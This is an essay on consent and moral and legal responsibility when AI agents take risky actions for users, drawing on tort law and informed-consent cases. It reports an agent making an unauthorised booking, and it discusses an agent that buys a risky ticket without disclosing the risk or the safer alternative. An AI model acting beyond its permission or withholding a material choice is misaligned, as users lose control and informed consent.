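# How delegating risky choices to AI changes moral responsibility and consent

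## Background on delegated risk, consent and responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions for a user with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent can book a flight, send an email or pay a bill itself. Most such actions carry some risk of loss. A user delegates a risk when the agent decides how much of it to accept while pursuing the user's goal. Philosophers and lawyers have fairly settled ideas about what counts as accepting a risk and who is responsible when it turns out badly. But they mostly have in mind someone who considered the risk and agreed to it, and when a risk is delegated there may be no such person.

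### What the user hands over

By December 2026 AI agents were ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's Dots, which run inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had just opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's rival product, Muse, takes a goal in plain words, helps the user draw up a plan and then carries out much of it by itself, according to Meta's September 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*. It can book travel, complete online forms and negotiate for the user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app.

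Both products require the user's permission for certain actions. Muse checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase. Steele (2026) explained in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that Dots users review the items and the total, select a card and approve the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI plans to later let users approve whole classes of purchase in advance, within limits such as a spending cap, a product category or a time period.

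Even when the user still has to approve the choice, the agent has already made much of the decision. It has searched, discarded most of what it found and selected one option. The user then approves an item at a price, and may learn nothing about the alternatives or how risky the selected option is.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) contrasts AI agents with chatbots. Chatbots mainly supply information and people decide what to do with it, whereas agents act without a person making that decision. People have long delegated decisions to others, and the paper points to financial advisers, lawyers and personal assistants, who act for clients under rules that range from professional codes to private arrangements. But a client can ask a human assistant for reasons, blame the assistant for a careless choice and, in a bad case, sue. Software can produce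 an explanation on request, but it cannot pay damages, and most people would hesitate to blame it.

### Ana's ticket

Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a trip to her sister's and keep the cost down, and gives it standing permission to buy. The agent finds a direct flight and a flight with a short layover that costs $150 less. With the layover, there is a 20% chance that Ana misses her connection and has to spend $600 on a new ticket and a night in a hotel. The agent buys the cheaper ticket. Ana receives a confirmation that gives the flight times and the price but doesn't show that there was a choice.

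Compared with the direct flight, Ana ends $150 up if the connection holds and $450 down if it fails ($600 less the $150 she saved). On average she gains:

0.8 × $150 − 0.2 × $450 = $120 − $90 = $30

So the gamble is slightly favourable on average, but its outcomes vary widely. If Ana's agent made ten independent bookings like this one, she could expect to be $300 ahead, but she would still have about a one-in-three chance of losing money overall. Whether an average gain of $30 is worth a one-in-five chance of losing $450 depends on her risk attitude, which is how much weight she gives to bad outcomes compared with good ones when the probabilities are known. Sensible people have different risk attitudes, and nobody asked Ana about hers.

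The example is deliberately mild. Some real bookings would not get this far, because United Airlines does not let AI agents book flights for travellers, citing security and possible breaches of federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, November 2026). Much more than $450 can also be at stake. In *Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) imagine a similar AI travel agent that picks an airline with a known safety problem, or a hotel in a dangerous neighbourhood, and ask who bears the harm and whether the traveller consented to it.

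Their doubt about consent rests largely on opacity. They argue that if even the developers cannot fully follow how a system reaches its choices, the user can hardly have given informed consent to those choices. Opacity is a real difficulty, but Ana's case shows another. Her agent's reasoning is one line of arithmetic, the odds are correct and the agent does what she told it to do, but she never saw the arithmetic. Even a perfectly transparent agent would leave her in the same position if it didn't tell her its reasoning.

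Whether Ana consented to the risk is settled when the trip is booked, and a late plane doesn't change the answer. If she hadn't agreed, a smooth trip doesn't supply her consent afterwards. But after a smooth trip, which happens four times in five, she will probably never find out about the risk, because its only trace is a lower bill.

### What makes consent valid

Consent is a permission that changes what other people may do to you. A surgeon who cuts into someone's knee commits a serious wrong unless the patient agreed. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) calls this power of consent "moral magic", a phrase from the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Heidi Hurd, and gives the example of borrowing and stealing, which can look identical to an onlooker. People can consent to risks as well as to acts. In tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injury,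 this appears as assumption of risk, the defence that the injured person knew of a danger and accepted it voluntarily.

Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent. For most purposes, they amount to capacity, information and voluntariness, along with a limit on scope that is implicit in Singh's description of consenting.

A person has the capacity to consent if they are old enough, mentally fit and able to understand what they are agreeing to, as Ana is. Singh adds attention, a condition that people often forget. A competent adult who presses a fingerprint reader while stepping off a bus has the capacity to consent but may not be paying enough attention to use it.

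Consent also requires that the person's relevant beliefs be true and reasonably complete, and that the party receiving permission has not misled them. Medicine has the most developed version of this requirement, informed consent, which is permission a patient gives after hearing the material risks and the alternatives. Ana knew in a general way that cheap tickets have drawbacks, but she did not know about this layover, the 20%, or the direct flight she could have had for $150 more.

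Consent is not voluntary if it is given under threat or, on most accounts, if one party uses its power over the other to extract it. The line between voluntary and involuntary consent is hard to draw. Singh asks whether consent is right when it comes from someone desperate, but does not answer. Ana's consent was clearly voluntary, since she could have booked the trip herself in fifteen minutes. It is harder to judge the consent of an employee whose company requires all travel to go through its agent.

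Scope is the condition of consent that delegation most obviously strains. Consent covers only what the person agreed to, so a patient who agrees to an operation on the left knee has not agreed to one on the right. In Singh's account, the person who consents gives up any moral objection to the other party "acting as specified". The user of an AI agent, however, specifies a goal and leaves open how the agent will pursue it, which is much of the product's appeal. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston who asked Muse to clear out his old emails and was delighted when it also found a way to save him $50, which he had not asked it to do. Meta's own employees were less pleased when, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026), the same agent made a booking without authorisation and took other actions they had not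 requested.

The unauthorised booking falls outside any permission the employees gave. Whether Ana permitted her ticket is less clear. It could be argued that she permitted any ticket that met her goal, which the risky one did, at a lower price. It could equally be argued that she permitted only the sort of ticket she would have recognised as ordinary, which would rule out one with a one-in-five chance of a night in an airport hotel. Her words fit both readings, and she had probably not formed a view when she spoke. Contracts raise the same problem. As Singh points out, no contract can specify every eventuality, so parties in a continuing business relationship leave room to renegotiate. An agent could similarly come back to ask the user. But each time it asks, the user takes that decision back, so an agent that asks about everything relieves the user of very little.

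These conditions reflect an older disagreement about what consent is. Some philosophers treat it as a state of mind, an inner choice. Others treat it as a communication that confers a power on someone else, as signing a deed does. Singh finds a weakness in each view. The first can't easily explain how an inner choice that nobody hears about gives another person a new permission, and the second has trouble with mistakes, where a person's words grant something they did not mean to grant. People usually say what they have in mind, so the two views rarely conflict in everyday life. They do conflict in Ana's case, because she plainly communicated a permission to buy but had no state of mind at all about the layover.

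### Four senses of responsibility

If the connection fails, Ana will want to know who is responsible, and she could mean several different things by that.

She might be asking who or what caused the loss. The causes include the late first flight, the agent's selection, her own instruction to keep costs down, and the design choices of the company that built the agent. Naming a cause does not by itself accuse anyone, since software and bad weather can both cause a loss.

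She might be asking who deserves blame. Causing the loss is not enough. The person must also have been able to act otherwise, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what was at stake. Ana did not know about the gamble, and the developers did not know about her. Some philosophers argue that in cases like this nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm, and they call this a responsibility gap.

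Singh borrows Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing, which is harming someone by acting without the consent that the act required, and culpability, which is acting without believing that one has that consent. A guest who leaves a party in a stranger's coat, sincerely thinking that the host had offered it, wrongs the owner but isn't culpable. A company that honestly reads a user's sign-up as permission for every kind of risk could be in the same position. If the company knows that nobody reads the sign-up screen, its excuse is much weaker.

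Who owes compensation is a separate question from who is to blame. A person or firm can owe money without having done anything blameworthy, as insurers do, and as employers do when an employee carelessly injures somebody in the course of work. The market for AI agents already has a modest example. Meta announced that when Muse pays through Link, a payment service from Stripe, eligible purchases are covered for lost or damaged items and for price drops. The buyer does not have to show that anyone was at fault. Similar cover could in principle extend to missed connections, and it would fully compensate Ana without settling who was to blame.

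Finally, responsibility can mean a duty to prevent harm, unlike blame and compensation, which follow it. A lifeguard is responsible for a beach in this sense even on a day when nobody drowns. Singh observes that writers on consent have mostly taken the view of a court deciding afterwards whether a violation occurred, and that designers of AI agents also need a forward-looking view, because they must decide in advance when an agent should stop and ask permission. Whoever can most easily make the agent flag a tight connection is a natural candidate for this duty, and that is unlikely to be Ana.

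Each of the four senses of responsibility can apply to a different party. Much confusion in arguments about AI agents comes from inferring one sense from another without further argument, for instance going from "the user started it" (cause) to "the user should pay" (compensation).

### Negligence, and risks chosen or imposed

Courts in common-law countries handle most accidental harm through the tort of negligence, which requires a claimant to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, if a van driver glances at a phone and hits a cyclist, the driver owed the cyclist a duty of care, as all road users owe one another. The driver breached it by driving less carefully than a reasonably careful person would. The breach caused the injury because the driver would otherwise have braked in time, and the injury was of a foreseeable kind. The cyclist's broken wrist is the damage. If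 any of the four elements is missing, the claim fails, however badly the driver behaved.

Each element becomes harder to apply when an AI agent chose the act. Breach is the hardest, because the court must compare the conduct of a person or company with the reasonable standard, and the nearest human decision may be a line in a design document written a year earlier. Ana's loss is also purely financial, and courts are much more reluctant to award damages in negligence for lost money than for physical injury. She would probably do better to rely on any contract she has with the company that supplies the agent.

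The distinction between chosen and imposed risk matters to both consent and negligence. A chosen risk is one that a person accepts for themselves, as a climber does on a rock face. An imposed risk is one that somebody else exposes them to without their agreement, as when the same climber endangers walkers below by kicking stones loose. Even if the two risks are equally large, the climber has given up a complaint that the walkers still have.

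Ana's case has features of both chosen and imposed risk. If she had compared the two fares and bought the cheaper one, she would have chosen the risk, and a missed connection would be her own bad luck. If a stranger had secretly swapped her direct ticket for the risky one and left her the $150, the stranger would have imposed the risk, even though the swap was worth $30 to her on average. In fact, she set the goal, gave permission and kept the savings, but she did not pick the risk or know it was there. She clearly had the capacity to consent, and nobody forced her, but she had little information, and the scope of what she allowed is open to argument. Which conditions of consent can a user still meet when a machine picks the particular risk?

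## When knowing about a danger defeats a user's claim

For nearly two centuries, courts have had to decide whether injured people accepted the risk that hurt them, usually because defendants wanted to avoid liability. This defense, called assumption of risk, can defeat a claim even when the defendant was careless. It is the closest thing in tort law to a theory of consent to risk, and it depends on two of the conditions for valid consent, information and voluntariness.

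### How the defence works

In *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the law professor Amy Stein dates the defence's American origin to 1842, in disputes between employers and workers. The leading case of that year was *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Rail Road*. Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver paid two dollars a day, lost his right hand because another employee had left a switch in the wrong position. The Massachusetts court refused to make the company pay. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw reasoned that a worker accepts the ordinary dangers of the job, including careless colleagues, and that the wage reflects them. Shaw presumed this bargain without requiring proof that Farwell had considered the danger or that his wage included compensation for it.

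Lawyers expressed the principle in the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which Stein translates as "to a willing person, injury is not done". Few people object to the maxim, but it is hard to decide who was willing, and modern courts demand more proof of willingness than Shaw did.

The defendant must prove four things for this defence to succeed. If a climber hires a rope from an outdoor centre and falls when it snaps, the centre would have to prove that she saw the fraying, knew a frayed rope was dangerous, appreciated the nature and extent of the danger, and climbed on it voluntarily. The defence fails if she noticed the fraying but thought it was harmless wear.

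Most courts apply a subjective test of knowledge, asking what the climber herself understood, given her age and experience. What a sensible person would probably have understood is at most evidence of that. Contributory negligence, the older defence that the injured person was careless, uses an objective test that compares her conduct with a reasonable person's. So a beginner who should have spotted the danger but didn't may have been negligent without having assumed the risk.

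### Waivers, inherent risks and known carelessness

The defence comes in three forms. In express assumption of risk, a person agrees in advance, normally in writing, to bear harm that the defendant's carelessness may cause. A ski resort waiver is the usual example. According to Stein, at least 46 of the 50 states allowed such waivers in January 2022. Many waivers cover only ordinary negligence, so the company remains liable for gross negligence, and some courts require the waiver to use the word "negligence".

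Courts also strike down waivers on grounds of public policy, and the best-known American authority is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). Hugo Tunkl had to sign a release before a university hospital in Los Angeles would admit him. The form freed the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid, because the contract affected the public interest, and it described the marks of such a contract:

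- The business is of a kind generally thought suitable for public regulation.
- The service is of great importance, and often a practical necessity, to some members of the public.
- The provider offers it to anyone who meets certain standards.
- The provider has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
- The provider uses a standard form, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence.
- The customer's person or property is under the provider's control and exposed to its carelessness.

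A waiver can be invalid without meeting all six Tunkl factors, and the terms of service for an AI agent plausibly meet several. Ana clicked on standard terms she could not negotiate, she could not have paid more to keep her right to sue, and she put her money and accounts under the agent's control. But the service was not a necessity, at least for holiday travel she could have booked herself. In the cases Stein collects, courts enforced waivers for cheerleading and overnight camping because both were optional. A patient whose clinic takes appointments only through an AI agent would be closer to Tunkl's position.

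Makers of AI products already write clauses that limit their liability. The Tesla warranty that Stein examines excludes indirect losses and caps direct damages at the car's market value, even for claims of gross negligence. She doubts that the clause would stop every lawsuit, because it leaves out strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and a court might find such a broad term contrary to public policy.

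Implied primary assumption of risk requires no document and covers dangers that belong to the activity itself, such as falling while skiing. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), James Murphy had broken his kneecap falling on the Flopper, a Coney Island ride where people tried to keep their footing on a moving belt. New York's highest court denied him damages. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that Murphy had accepted the ride's obvious and necessary dangers, having watched other people tumble before he got on. The case would have been different, Cardozo added, if the dangers had been obscure, or so serious that a visitor would assume somebody had taken precautions against them. Many of the risks that AI agents take for their users are similarly obscure.

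*Knight v. Jewett* (1992) shifted the focus away from the injured person's state of mind. Kendra Knight was playing touch football at a Super Bowl party when Michael Jewett ran into her and stepped on her hand. She eventually lost a finger. The California Supreme Court ruled against her because players in such a game owe each other only a duty not to injure intentionally or act so recklessly that their conduct falls outside the ordinary range of the sport. Whether a duty existed depended on the nature of the activity and the parties' roles in it, not on what Knight knew or had agreed to.

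Under that approach, if a court decided that errors are as inherent in AI agents as falls are in skiing, a user could lose without the court considering what they had understood. Two limits make this less likely. First, *Knight* preserved a duty not to increase the risks beyond those inherent in the activity. Missed connections are inherent in air travel, but an agent that picks a tight connection without mentioning it arguably increases that risk. Second, a California appeal court, in a case Stein cites, has confined the primary form of assumption of risk in product cases to extraordinary circumstances.

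In the remaining form, implied secondary assumption of risk, the defendant has been careless, and the injured person knows it and goes ahead anyway. The standard illustration is a man who enters a burning building that somebody else negligently set alight. Courts disagree about whether he should lose his claim if his choice was reasonable, such as going in to rescue a child. Going in for a favourite hat is unreasonable and looks much like ordinary carelessness.

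### What comparative fault changed

Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, an injured person who was at all careless recovered nothing. Most states have replaced it with comparative fault, which reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault. That change made the secondary form hard to justify. A person who carelessly failed to notice a danger would receive reduced damages, while one who noticed it and carelessly carried on would receive nothing, even though the defendant had wronged both in the same way. Many courts therefore merged the secondary form into comparative fault, as California did in *Knight*.

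A numerical example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose Marcus lets his car's driver-assistance system steer while he reads a message. The system fails to detect a stopped lorry, and Marcus is injured in the crash. A jury values his injuries at $1 million and finds the manufacturer at fault, but assigns Marcus 30% of the blame because he knew he was supposed to watch the road. In a second version, he is watching a film, and the jury assigns him 60%.

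| Rule | Marcus 30% at fault | Marcus 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Full bar | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | $700,000 | $400,000 |
| Comparative fault with a 50% cut-off | $700,000 | $0 |

A full bar makes the percentages irrelevant. It applies in the four states (and the District of Columbia) that, by Stein's account, still used pure contributory negligence in 2022, and it applies elsewhere if the manufacturer succeeds with assumption of risk as a separate defence. Under pure comparative fault, each extra percentage point of blame costs Marcus $10,000. With a cut-off, the points near the middle are worth far more. At 49% he receives $510,000 and at 51% he receives nothing, so the manufacturer's lawyers have every reason to argue about what he knew. (States with a cut-off differ on whether exactly 50% is too much.)

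More than half the states have rejected some part of the old defence, in most cases only its secondary form. Eleven jurisdictions keep all its forms as defences distinct from contributory negligence. Massachusetts and Connecticut have abolished it by statute, and Stein concludes from the other 48 states that the doctrine is "alive and well". Her count is generous, since it includes states that have kept only part of the doctrine. But she is right that where a court no longer treats a user's knowledge as a complete defence, a jury can still use it to raise the user's share of the fault.

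Courts in many states don't let a manufacturer escape strict liability for a defective product by showing that the user was merely careless, for instance in failing to discover the defect. They do allow a limited assumption-of-risk defense, which commonly requires proof that the user knew of the defect itself and unreasonably went ahead. Manufacturers therefore have a particular interest in proving that the user knew.

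### Willing users who don't know the risk

Stein argues that early adopters of a new technology easily satisfy the "voluntarily" half of the defence, because they are often eager to try the product and could have done without it. But they rarely satisfy the "knowingly" half, because the product is new and complicated, and few of them have any training in how it works.

Court cases about other technologies support her point about knowledge. When electricity was spreading through American cities, courts held that a carpenter who died of an electric shock had not assumed that risk, because he was not an electrician and did not know the work was unsafe. Courts ruled the same way for a novice skier hurt on a chairlift and a first-time rider of a mechanical bull. They ruled differently when the injured person had relevant training. An electrician with more than ten years' experience had assumed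 the risk of a shock, and a factory worker properly trained to operate a moulding robot had assumed the risk of being injured by it.

None of these cases required the injured person to understand the machinery. Stein observes that most passengers could not explain how a train or plane works, and that knowing how a technology works is different from knowing its risks. With AI, though, even specialists may not know about a risk until it causes an accident. Her example is a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed because the system failed to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky. If the engineers had not foreseen that failure, the driver could hardly have accepted the risk.

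A court that reads "knowingly" broadly could hold that everyone understands new technology to be risky, that early adopters had alternatives, and that they therefore accepted whatever happened. Nearly every injured user would then lose. If the court instead required a real understanding of the particular system's dangers, almost no user without a background in computing would qualify, and the defence would be useless to AI companies. Stein wants to keep the defence between these extremes, partly by borrowing disclosure rules from medical consent. She also sees a benefit in making the defence difficult to win, because requiring companies to explain the risks before they can use it gives them a reason to do so.

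Knowledge of a danger also spreads as a technology becomes familiar. After the Civil War, Georgia law presumed railways negligent when they injured people, but as trains became familiar, the courts expected passengers to look after themselves. Between 1865 and 1880, the state's supreme court decided almost 60% of its passenger-injury cases for the railways. For trampolines, the change went the other way. Courts at first readily held that users had assumed the risk, but as injuries accumulated, insurers and standard-setters began to treat the equipment as dangerous, and its design and warnings improved. Familiarity with AI agents could therefore weaken users' claims or raise what courts and customers expect of the companies.

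As Stein herself acknowledges, the claim that voluntariness is easy to establish fits private users best. Courts more readily treat recreation as voluntary than work or daily transport, so an employee who has to use the company's AI agent has a good answer to the defence. People who never chose the technology, such as injured bystanders, have a better one.

### Does knowing that agents make mistakes count?

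By now most users of AI agents have heard that agents make mistakes. Whether that is knowledge of the risk depends on how closely the risk has to match what the user knew. Before her trip, Ana could have known any of the following:

1. AI agents sometimes make mistakes.
2. An AI agent told to keep costs down may choose a flight with a short layover.
3. This ticket carries a 20% chance of a missed connection, which would leave her $450 worse off than the direct flight.

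She knew at most that agents make mistakes. The *Restatement (Second)*, an influential summary of American tort law, requires the injured person to appreciate "the danger itself", including its nature, character and extent. Stein cites a case about a mechanic who knew in general that welding could start fires. In 2014, a federal court in Minnesota held that this was not enough to show he had assumed the risk of a flame caused by drilling. Knowing that agents make mistakes is even further from appreciating the danger of a tight connection.

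Some authority also favors defendants. In a 1976 California case, the court remarked that a defendant need not prove the injured person knew of the specific defect if that person knew they were placing themselves in danger. Some dangers are so plain that courts won't believe an adult who denies knowing about them. A user who tells an agent to put their savings into whatever might double by Friday can't plausibly claim surprise at a loss, even if they never learned which shares the agent bought.

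A general warning about mistakes has a further defect in Ana's case, because her agent didn't make a mistake. The danger arose because the agent correctly pursued a goal she had stated loosely. Even if she had read and believed the warning, she would have been watching for the wrong problem, such as a ticket for the wrong day. Delegated risk often arises this way, so warnings about unreliability are weak evidence that the user accepted that risk.

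The voluntariness element also becomes harder to prove. In a 1978 case about a meat-slicing machine, an Illinois court quoted an earlier ruling that a person assumes a product's risk only by a "considered choice", not through momentary inattention. Ana made a considered choice to use an agent, but she did not choose the layover. A company would have to argue that choosing the agent includes choosing whatever the agent picks. Stein rejects that inference, arguing that deciding to engage with AI cannot amount to accepting every risk that comes with it.

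Experience could change the result. If Ana's agent had already booked her six tight connections and she had missed two of them, she would know the risk. If she then left her instruction unchanged, a court could reasonably find that she had accepted the risk of missing the next one. The same would be true if the agent had shown her both fares and the odds and she had tapped "buy". Disclosure improves the user's choice, but it also gives the company a defence against her claim.

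### Preferring the risk

Knowing about a danger and freely accepting it may not be enough to defeat a user's claim. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, in *Assumption of Risk and Consent in the Law of Torts* (1987), proposed a stricter test, which he called full preference. The injured person must have preferred the risky option to the safer alternative the defendant should have offered, not just to having nothing.

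A tenant whose landlord has left the only staircase broken knows it is dangerous but uses it every day, because otherwise she could never leave home. She prefers broken stairs to none, but she would much rather have had the repaired stairs that the landlord owed her, so on Simons's test she hasn't consented. A passenger who enjoys speeding and urges the driver to do it is different, because he could have had a careful driver and didn't want one. In later work, which Stein cites, Simons would keep the defence only for narrow cases like this, where the victim prefers the risk and insists on the relationship with the person who creates it.

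Most injured users of AI agents would meet the older test of knowledge more easily than this one. Marcus may have known that his car sometimes missed stopped vehicles and still preferred it to driving without assistance, but he would surely have preferred the same car with a working detector. The dispute is then whether the manufacturer owed him that car. If a reliable detector was feasible at a reasonable price, he didn't fully prefer the risk. If no manufacturer could have built one, the imperfect car may have been the best option anyone owed him, and his decision to use it looks more like consent.

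For Ana, the relevant alternative is an agent that would have shown her both tickets. The agent chose the ticket, so we can't tell from the purchase which one she would have chosen. A company might predict her preference from her instruction to keep costs down, and that prediction may be accurate, but Simons's test concerns a preference the person actually had.

Users sometimes do prefer a risky option to a safer one. Someone who reads what an agent's confirmation prompts prevent, then turns them off because they are slow, has compared the two options and chosen the faster one. If the agent then buys the wrong thing and a prompt would have caught the mistake, the case for leaving the loss with the user is strong. The case is much weaker for a harm that no prompt would have mentioned.

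### The case for dropping the defence

In *Risks Not Assumed*, Sean Chamberlain (2026) argues that courts should never apply assumption of risk to harms caused by AI. Chamberlain reasons that AI poses serious dangers to the public, that many people are not fully aware of them because the technology is new, and that these dangers fall outside the doctrine's purposes and settled limits. In Chamberlain's view, extending the doctrine to them would revive a harmful version of the defence that conflicts with modern legal standards, and would let developers avoid liability while their victims recovered nothing. Chamberlain does not call for an end to AI development, and accepts that developers may limit their liability in other ways.

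The history supports the warning about reversion. In *Farwell* the court presumed that a worker who took the wage had accepted the danger, and a court that presumed the same of anyone who signs up for an AI agent would be repeating Shaw's reasoning. But the argument's first step, that users don't know the risks, doesn't justify excluding the defence completely. If a user didn't know the risks, the defence already fails in that user's case because the defendant can't prove knowledge. Most users' ignorance is no reason to protect the occasional user who did know, such as a safety engineer who deliberately runs an agent in a mode she has reported as dangerous.

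A better argument for exclusion is that courts make mistakes about what users knew. Juries infer knowledge from evidence such as warnings and experience, and a company can produce a warning for almost anything. If the defence is all-or-nothing, one wrong inference costs an injured person the entire award. Under comparative fault, a jury that wrongly thought Marcus knew about the faulty detector might raise his share from 30% to 40%, which would cost him $100,000 rather than the $700,000 he would lose under a full bar. That is a good reason to abandon the full bar for implied assumption of risk. Courts could still reduce the damages of a user who was reckless.

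### What AI companies have argued

AI companies have begun to argue in court that the user is to blame, though they don't always call this defense assumption of risk. The most closely watched case involves a chatbot rather than an agent. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Carrier Management (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

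OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It also argued that, to the extent that "any 'cause'" could be attributed to the event, the harm resulted from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. TechSpot reports that OpenAI cited its terms of service, which prohibited users from seeking advice about self-harm and included a provision that users should not rely on the output "as a sole source of truth". Under the limitation of liability, which Asianet Newsable also describes, users accepted that their use of ChatGPT was "at your sole risk".

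That last phrase is effectively an express assumption of risk. The rest of the argument is about misuse, which means the user went outside what the product was for, whereas assumption of risk means the user accepted a danger that comes with the product. The Raine family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reports.

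OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This could help OpenAI considerably on causation and on whether it took enough care. It fits less well with the claim that the use was unforeseeable, because a company whose software responds to signs of crisis with referrals has evidently foreseen that people in crisis will use it.

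The 16-year-old's age puts his capacity to consent in doubt, and courts are wary of waivers that apply to children. Stein cites a Florida decision that refused to enforce a waiver of a company's liability for injury to a minor. That decision doesn't bind a California court, but California law generally lets minors disown their contracts. Apart from the contract, a defendant pleading implied assumption of risk would have to prove that the distressed boy understood the nature and extent of the harm that prolonged chatbot conversations could do to him, a danger very few adults could have described in early 2025.

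No court was reported to have ruled on these defences by early December 2026. On 3 February, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined *Raine* with eleven other suits and paused them all until a coordinating trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

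By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a service, strict product liability would not apply and the families would have to prove negligence. Charbel Habib, the father in the newest case, told reporters that his 15-year-old son would never have touched ChatGPT had he known there was a risk. This claim directly denies the knowledge element, though the court may not accept it.

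AB 316, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* bill on defences, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This gives them more reason to argue about what the user did and knew.

A German court addressed the user's knowledge more directly in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check the summaries and that they generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own and "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The decision concerned responsibility for published statements under German law, so it doesn't settle how an American court would apply assumption of risk. Schneier also writes as though the ruling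 might not survive. But the rejected argument relies on the same general warning that failed in Ana's case, and it has the same weakness. Tests earlier in 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, but knowing that rate doesn't tell a reader which summaries are wrong.

A Canadian tribunal dealt with a similar argument in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the customer could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

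A person can check a search summary or a chatbot's answer before acting on it. An AI agent with standing permission to buy makes the purchase before the person can check it, so Ana already owned her ticket when the confirmation arrived.

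## What a user would have to be told

A user who is told only that AI agents make mistakes knows too little to accept any particular risk. Medicine has the most detailed rules about what people must be told before they agree to something dangerous, and Stein proposes that courts apply two features of those rules when AI injures someone.

### From battery to negligence

A patient's right to refuse treatment grew out of battery, the tort of touching someone without their permission. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon decided her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. He did it skilfully, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that it was still a battery because she hadn't agreed to it.

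Battery fits less well when the patient agreed to the operation but was never told about its dangers, because she did permit the touching. Most American courts now treat the doctor's silence as negligence instead. Stein cites *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), in which California's highest court noted that earlier courts had split between the two theories, and itself chose negligence. The change made these claims harder to win. A patient can sue for battery without showing that she suffered any injury or would have refused, but for negligence she must show that the risk she wasn't told about harmed her and that the information would have changed the decision.

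Mistakes by AI agents fall into similar groups. The booking that Meta's employees never authorised is like the operation on the wrong ear. Ana's ticket is like the undisclosed danger, because she agreed to a purchase but nobody told her about the tight connection.

### What a doctor must disclose

American states use two standards to decide whether a doctor told a patient enough. Under the professional standard, the jury compares the doctor's disclosure with what similarly skilled doctors in a similar community would have told the patient, so the standard is low if doctors there habitually say little. Under the prudent-patient standard, the jury asks what a reasonable patient would have wanted to consider before deciding.

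The leading authority for the prudent-patient standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when William Spence operated on his back without mentioning a risk of paralysis, which Spence later put at about 1%. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. Within hours he had lost the use of his legs, and he still needed crutches years later. Spence testified that mentioning the risk might frighten patients away from surgery they needed.

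The court rejected that as a general excuse and ordered a new trial. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding. The court made exceptions for emergencies and for patients whom the disclosure itself would seriously harm. Doctors also don't have to mention dangers that the average person already knows about, such as infection.

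The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she believed most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities. The obstetrician's explanation damaged her case, because patients would plainly want to know about a risk that would lead most of them to choose differently.

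*Montgomery* requires doctors to take reasonable care that patients know about the material risks and any reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable patient would attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court added that a doctor can't satisfy the duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail or routinely collecting a signature.

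The duty to name alternatives would help Ana most. A fact sheet about air travel could have covered missed connections without mentioning the direct flight that cost $150 more. An agent can't describe every ticket it rejected, just as a doctor can't describe every possible treatment. The UK Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that professional judgement determines which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. Telling Ana about one safer ticket and its price would have been enough.

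A patient whose doctor told her too little can still lose her case if she can't show that fuller disclosure would have changed her decision. Stein explains that American courts generally ask whether a reasonably prudent person in the patient's condition would have refused the procedure if fully informed. The court in *Canterbury* preferred this objective test because an injured patient testifies with hindsight and may sincerely believe that she would have refused. British courts ask what the particular patient would have done, and Montgomery won partly because the judges accepted that she would have chosen a caesarean.

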